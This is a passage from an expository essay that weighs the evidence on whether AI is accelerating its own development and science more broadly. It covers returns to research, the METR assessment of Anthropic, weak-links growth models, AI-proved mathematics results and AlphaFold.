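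Over seven years, a gain of 2.5-fold a year compounds to roughly 700-fold, and a sixfold gain to 280,000-fold.

The estimates differ partly because some leave out gains made after pretraining. At that stage, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. This can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss, so estimates based on that loss miss the improvement.

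Gains in efficiency also depend on the scale of training. Hans Gundlach and co-authors retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, then projected the results to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale, so someone who trained only small models would have seen little of the progress.

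### Algorithms against computing power

For the largest models, researchers usually estimate efficiency as a remainder, as economists do with TFP. They take the improvement in a model's abilities and subtract the part that extra computation explains. Errors in the computation figures therefore cause errors in the efficiency estimate, and AI companies have published few computation figures since 2024.

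Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and extra computing power for the rest. His simulations allow for a share from 31 to 71 percent for algorithms. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pretraining losses of models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The losses fall over time, but better algorithms and more computing power both lower them, so the losses alone can't show how much each contributed.

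Computing power also affects how quickly researchers find better algorithms, because they need it to test ideas even if the final training run is modest. In 2024, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Returns to research in software

Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research, r, for the chess program Stockfish from its record between 2013 and 2024. That record includes a jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network. Tadepalli compares their result with later ones by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Eth and Davidson.

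| Estimate | Software | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

These values of r are well above the value for the American economy, which is about 0.3. Most of the ranges include 1, and whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal for AI.

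The choice of input is again a problem. An estimate that counts only researchers leaves out the computers they use for experiments, whose number has also grown enormously. Cunningham and colleagues include both, and assume that efficiency, staff and computing for experiments all triple each year, which gives an r of 1. But they have no data on how companies divide their budgets between staff and computing, or on how much companies spend to run AI systems that help with research. That spending has recently soared. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

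### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets twice as many of them run. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the law of motion becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant × A^(lambda − beta).

Growth speeds up if lambda is greater than beta, that is, if r is greater than 1. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows even though no human is needed. Under this law, automation alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

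| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15 percent longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.26 | 13 percent shorter |
| 1.89 | 28 percent shorter |

The table assumes a lambda of 1. A lower lambda with the same r brings every row closer to "the same". If the first doubling took nine months and r stayed at 1.89, efficiency would become infinite after about 32 months, so the law would have to fail before then. Chips have an r of about 5 by Bloom and colleagues' figures, higher than any estimate for software, but denser chips did not supply most of the research behind the next generation.

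### The 15 percent threshold

AI currently does only part of AI research. For that case, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if

r × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI tests into one scale of capability. In past data, each extra point on the index took about 15 percent more efficiency or computing power (1/6.5, in logarithmic terms). With r at 1, gaining the next point equally fast also takes about 15 percent more research effort. If a one-point gain makes AI research more than 15 percent more productive, AI supplies that extra effort, and progress speeds up without more staff or computers.

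Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent, a program that writes and tests code on its own. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have taken a ninefold gain.

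The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people judge their own productivity poorly. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain would be only 4 percent per point. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, because Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Other METR staff disagree, and the inference holds only if each line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old.

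An average over 16 points also wouldn't show a recent rise in the gain per point. If productivity rose by a factor of 1.2 over the first eight points and 3.33 over the last eight, the total increase would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 16 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

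The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 percent figure. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold drops to about 8 percent and AI has already passed it. If r is 0.83, it rises to about 19 percent. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for deciding whether acceleration has begun.

### More AI researchers or more able ones

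Tadepalli objects to measuring research effort with a single number, because doing so assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. He argues that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

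Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI software to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If people must do a fifth of the work and nothing can replace that part, even infinitely fast AI makes research at most five times as fast. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

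Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that an AI system completes half of the time. The longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still requires people. He then removes the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra computing, and divides each kind of progress by the growth in research staff.

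| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns in efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Returns in capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

The 49 percent is the share of 200,000 simulations in which both conditions held, not a forecast. The simulations used inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else would.

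That rate pools four estimates that differ widely. The returns in efficiency would be 1.36 using the estimate based on the computing needed to run AI models, which is the closest to what the model requires. They would be about 0.1 using only the gains that Gundlach et al. found to be independent of scale. The result for capability also assumes that real research tasks resemble METR's 96 test tasks, which have clear goals and known completion times.

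### Experiments, data and other bottlenecks

Tadepalli's model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which may be the largest obstacle. An AI system can propose a thousand training methods in a day, but someone has to run them to find out which work. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and their results ranged from not at all to quite well.

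The dependence of efficiency on scale could be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where T is the computing used for training. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that they do nothing until the company gets more computers. This would stop an acceleration that relied on software alone. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale simply because their companies were buying more computers every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work without it.

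Data may matter as much as algorithms. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most measured algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered pretraining text. Companies can filter out bad text only once, but practice tasks for reinforcement learning look easier to expand, and AI systems could help to write them.

Individual parts of the software can also have little room for improvement. If the code that performs a model's arithmetic already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double efficiency. If training costs are split equally between two processes and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, total costs fall by just under half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. AI software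 as a whole has no known limit like the Carnot limit for heat engines, because nobody knows the minimum computation needed to train a model of a given ability.

### Whether the acceleration has begun

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had recently improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for the assessment. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the speedup was a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

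Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data is analysed. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these judgements. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

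*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 looks similar, and may be the same advance arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly supports this explanation, since it found an acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about 2026.

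Even if AI assistance caused the whole speed-up, a doubled pace would not by itself be self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's staff and computers were growing too. But a single jump in research effort is unlikely to explain the doubling, because with lambda and beta at 1 and efficiency tripling every year, half of the extra growth from such a jump would fade in under five months. If the pace has stayed high for a year, either effective research effort has kept growing faster than before or researchers have found a more productive line of research, such as reinforcement learning.

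In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computation and data, would have suggested that the decline would slow.

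OpenAI was also changing how much computation it used, so this is not a sevenfold acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the fall is catch-up, and the rate should drop again. The new trend covers less than a year, which is too short to rule this out.

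Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Direct tests of AI systems as researchers give mixed results. In Anthropic's own comparison, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. In other tests reported by AI companies, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

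Cunningham and colleagues find these results hard to compare on a common scale, and test questions differ from the problems that arise in training a real language model. The evidence on whether AI can supply good ideas is also mixed. Chenglei Si and co-authors found that AI-generated research ideas earned high ratings compared with human ones, while Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found that AI systems were weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

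## Claims that AI will deliver a century of progress in a decade

Some forecasters expect AI to speed up nearly all of science and technology, not just AI software. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think that once AI systems can do as much research as all human scientists combined, a century of technological progress within about ten years is more likely than not. They expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and possibly much sooner.

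### Amodei's case for biology

Amodei counts the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, controlling laboratory robots or telling people which experiments to do.

He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial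 immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

This argument relies on hindsight. Bacteria have thousands of odd features, and in 1990 nobody knew which would prove useful. Biologists spent some of those 25 years on experiments that a cleverer biologist would also have needed.

Amodei does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He sees clinical trials as less of an obstacle, arguing that most are slow because most new drugs barely work and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. The mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked very well, were approved in nine months.

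His boldest prediction is that the human lifespan will double to 150 years. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from preventing child deaths, a gain rich countries can't repeat. If record life expectancy kept rising at its old pace of 2.4 years a decade, it would go from 87 to about 111 in a century. He accepts that going further would take treatments that slow ageing. Nobody can quickly test whether a treatment lets people live to 150, so he hopes researchers will find reliable biological markers of ageing to use in trials instead.

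### What a tenfold pace would require

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their calculation on the law of motion. They set lambda at 0.75 and beta at 2.4, an alternative pair of values that Bloom and colleagues give for the American economy.

1. At the normal pace, research effort grows by 4 percent a year, so technology grows by 4 × 0.75/2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. Over a century, technology improves about 3.5-fold.
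2. To fit that century into a decade, technology has to grow by 12.5 percent a year. The growth rate is proportional to effort^0.75, so effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5.
3. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast as before. To keep up the pace, effort has to grow by 12.5 × 2.4/0.75, or 40 percent a year.
4. After ten years, effort is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times its original level.

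The jump alone is nearly as large as the whole rise in American research effort since the 1930s. If effort instead grows smoothly from its present level, they calculate that it must roughly double every year, a thousandfold rise over the decade. (Solving the law exactly gives higher totals, about 1,200-fold with the jump and 2,700-fold without it.)

The size of the jump depends heavily on lambda, but the 40 percent does not, because it depends on the ratio of lambda to beta, which past growth fixes.

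| Lambda | Matching beta | Initial jump in effort | Total rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10-fold | 290-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 21.5-fold | 620-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 100-fold | 2,900-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 10,000-fold | 290,000-fold |

MacAskill and Moorhouse think lambda could be closer to 1 for AI than for people, because a new copy of an AI model is as able as the first, unlike many new human recruits. But copies of one model may be more likely than different people to try the same idea, which would lower lambda.

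Even the last row requires less research effort than they expect AI to supply. In their conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers, AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year and the computing power available to run it doubles every year. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the law of motion with their values, that would improve technology about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the normal pace.

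Calling this scenario "conservative" is generous, because it assumes that efficiency improves 10,000-fold while the computing power used to train the largest models doesn't grow at all. Many of the largest efficiency gains so far have worked only at greater scale. Even so, AI effort could grow much more slowly than fivefold a year and still reach the thousandfold rise.

A century of progress is also a smaller gain if technology grows additively, as Philippon argues. If his trend for the United States continued, TFP would rise less than twofold over the next hundred years, compared with 3.5-fold in this calculation.

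### When research needs experiments

So far the calculation treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which

effort = (cognitive labour)^0.7 × (physical inputs)^0.3.

Physical inputs include equipment and hands-on work. The value 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If physical inputs stay fixed, cognitive labour has to grow more to compensate. The table extends the calculation to other shares, with lambda at 0.75.

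| Cognitive share of research | Initial jump in cognitive labour | Growth per year afterward | Total rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5-fold | 40% | 620-fold |
| 0.7 | 80-fold | 57% | 7,400-fold |
| 0.5 | 460-fold | 80% | 170,000-fold |
| 0.3 | 28,000-fold | 133% | 130-million-fold |

The ten-million-fold rise in their conservative scenario is enough for every row except the last. However, this formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In a less favourable version, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, technology's growth rate rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then gives growth of 19.6 percent a year, 13 times the 1.5 percent that this version takes as normal. That is still enough for a century of progress in a decade, but this version ignores that ideas tend to get harder to find, and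 they concede that the case is no longer clear once they include this.

Proponents expect the physical limits on research to loosen for several reasons. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most informative experiments, get more out of existing data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories.

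Another of their reasons is more doubtful. They argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a century's worth could happen even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and other fast fields advanced enough. They admit in a footnote that this does not apply neatly to TFP, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy.

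### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles I. Jones and Tonetti (2026) present a model in which production needs many different tasks, and fast progress in some cannot make up for slow progress in others. They call the tasks that improve slowest, and so hold back the total, weak links. The classic example of a weak link is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

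How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose there are two equally important tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. The rule is then

1/output = 1/(first task) + 1/(second task).

If people complete 2 units of each task, output is 1. If a machine then makes the first task free and unlimited, output rises only to 2.

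More generally, if a group of tasks accounts for a share s of total spending and the elasticity is e (below 1), unlimited amounts of those tasks multiply output by

(1/(1 − s))^(e/(1 − e)).

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| One third of the economy | +11% | +19% | +50% | +240% |
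| Half of the economy | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

Charles I. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and assume that cognitive labour accounts for a third of the economy, so AI that did all of it perfectly would raise output by about 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones that also gives a 19 percent gain, but with cognitive labour accounting for half of all inputs. That result matches an elasticity of 0.2.

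The history of computing supports a low elasticity. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their budgets on them as they got cheaper. Instead, computers' share of income in American private business peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 percent. Charles I. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make the user 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

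Under the same formula, the century-in-a-decade calculation depends heavily on this elasticity. Suppose cognitive work makes up 70 percent of research spending and becomes unlimited, while laboratories stay as they are. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can rise at most 3.3-fold, far short of the 21.5-fold jump. With an elasticity of 0.8, it can rise about 120-fold, enough for the jump but not to sustain that pace for ten years. The formula with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 has an elasticity of 1, so it has no such limit.

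### What automation did for past growth

Charles I. Jones and Tonetti find that automation has mattered a great deal to the American economy since 1950, though indirectly. A firm automates a task when a machine comes to cost the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

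They then calculate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of total costs, so improving the machines further would have added little.

The 87 percent estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Charles I. Jones and Tonetti had no historical record of which tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. If automation was half as fast as those estimates suggest, the machines' advantage could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year, and automation might explain very little. Lowering the elasticity to 0.1 reduces the 87 percent to 57 percent. An earlier version of the study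 attributed around half of growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a February 2026 talk.

Their projections add a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Slides from May by Charles I. Jones (2026), also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise the fast scenario's growth figure to 13 percent.

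A century of progress in a decade would mean income growing at ten times its usual rate, or about 20 percent a year. In the fast scenario, growth passes that rate some time between 2040 and 2060. Weak links therefore delay such rapid progress in this model but don't rule it out, and much depends on whether AI will make all machines improve as computers have.

### Whether AI will automate the slow tasks too

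*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to the model by the blogger Bayesian Investor, argues that AI has broken the historical trend because it can learn many kinds of task, while earlier machines did one job each. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Some weak links would remain, such as energy, but few would involve human labour. The main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and it is a large step to extend that trend to physical work such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night.

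MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect robots to take over physical work, and use Wright's law to estimate what the robots will cost. If humanoid robots get 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, as solar panels did, a 100,000-fold increase would cut their cost by 97.5 percent. But solar panels are one of the most favourable cases on record, and nuclear plants became more expensive as builders gained experience.

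Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for having new ideas improve every automated task at the same rate, when companies have a strong incentive to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in computers instead of with the human population. Adding them could relieve the labour shortage that slows growth in the model. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

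The point about digital workers seems stronger than the one about directed research. Companies have always tried to automate their most troublesome tasks, so the historical rate of automation already reflects those efforts. No earlier technology could add workers who learn new tasks, so a model fitted to past data is a poor guide to the effects of one that can. But digital workers can't do physical work such as wiring buildings, so a large economy-wide speed-up still depends on robots.

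### Mathematics as a favourable case

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than most fields, and in 2026 it produced several major results in both. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem in which someone has to set n switches to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each about three switches. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis implied that every method needs at least c^n steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 1. The AI found a method that beats this bound. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models had found the core of another such method on 16 October with no human input.

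In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP differs from VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers using formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications even for a large table, and the proofs show that no similarly short calculation exists for the permanent.

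Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, so the cognitive share of their research is close to 1. Their proofs are also easy to check. The AI companies released versions of these proofs for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so readers don't have to trust the AI. Automatic checking also gives companies an unlimited supply of practice problems for reinforcement learning, because a computer can mark the answers.

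These results are strong evidence that AI can now do mathematics that had defeated experts for decades. They don't show how much faster mathematics as a whole is advancing, because nobody has a unit for measuring its level. The direct effect on the economy may be small. A method can beat exponential time and still be too slow to use, and proving that no shortcut exists doesn't make any calculation faster. If weak links matter as much as Charles I. Jones and Tonetti think, faster mathematics won't raise output much unless it helps with slower tasks elsewhere.

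### Early evidence from other sciences

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) describes how scientists use AI, based on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed use AI every day. On average they report saving almost 7 hours a week, most of which they spend on more research.

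For someone who works 50 hours a week, saving 7 hours means doing the same work in 43, so research effort rises by about 16 percent. With a lambda of 0.75, progress would speed up by about 12 percent, whereas a century of progress in a decade would require a 900 percent increase. The figure could be too high, because people judge their own time savings poorly and many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. It could also be too low, because hours saved don't include research that was impossible before.

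The scientists also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from analysis and writing to experiments and validation. This is what the weak-links model predicts. The backlog doesn't prove there is a fixed limit, since it also gives laboratories a reason to expand and automate. But until they do, producing ideas faster mostly adds to the backlog. The survey also found a tendency towards safer questions, which would make the extra research less valuable than one would expect from the hours.

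AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks, makes it possible to test AI's effect on research without relying on scientists' opinions. It greatly sped up one step of biology and left most others unchanged, so several economists have studied its effects, including Mohnen and Gans (2026) in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would have taken millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. It does not explain why a protein folds as it does, and experiments still reveal details that matter for drug design, such as how other molecules attach to the protein.

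The number of new drugs approved in the United States has not jumped since AlphaFold2 appeared in 2021. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Any benefit should appear first in the number and quality of candidates that enter trials, and should not appear in approvals until the 2030s.
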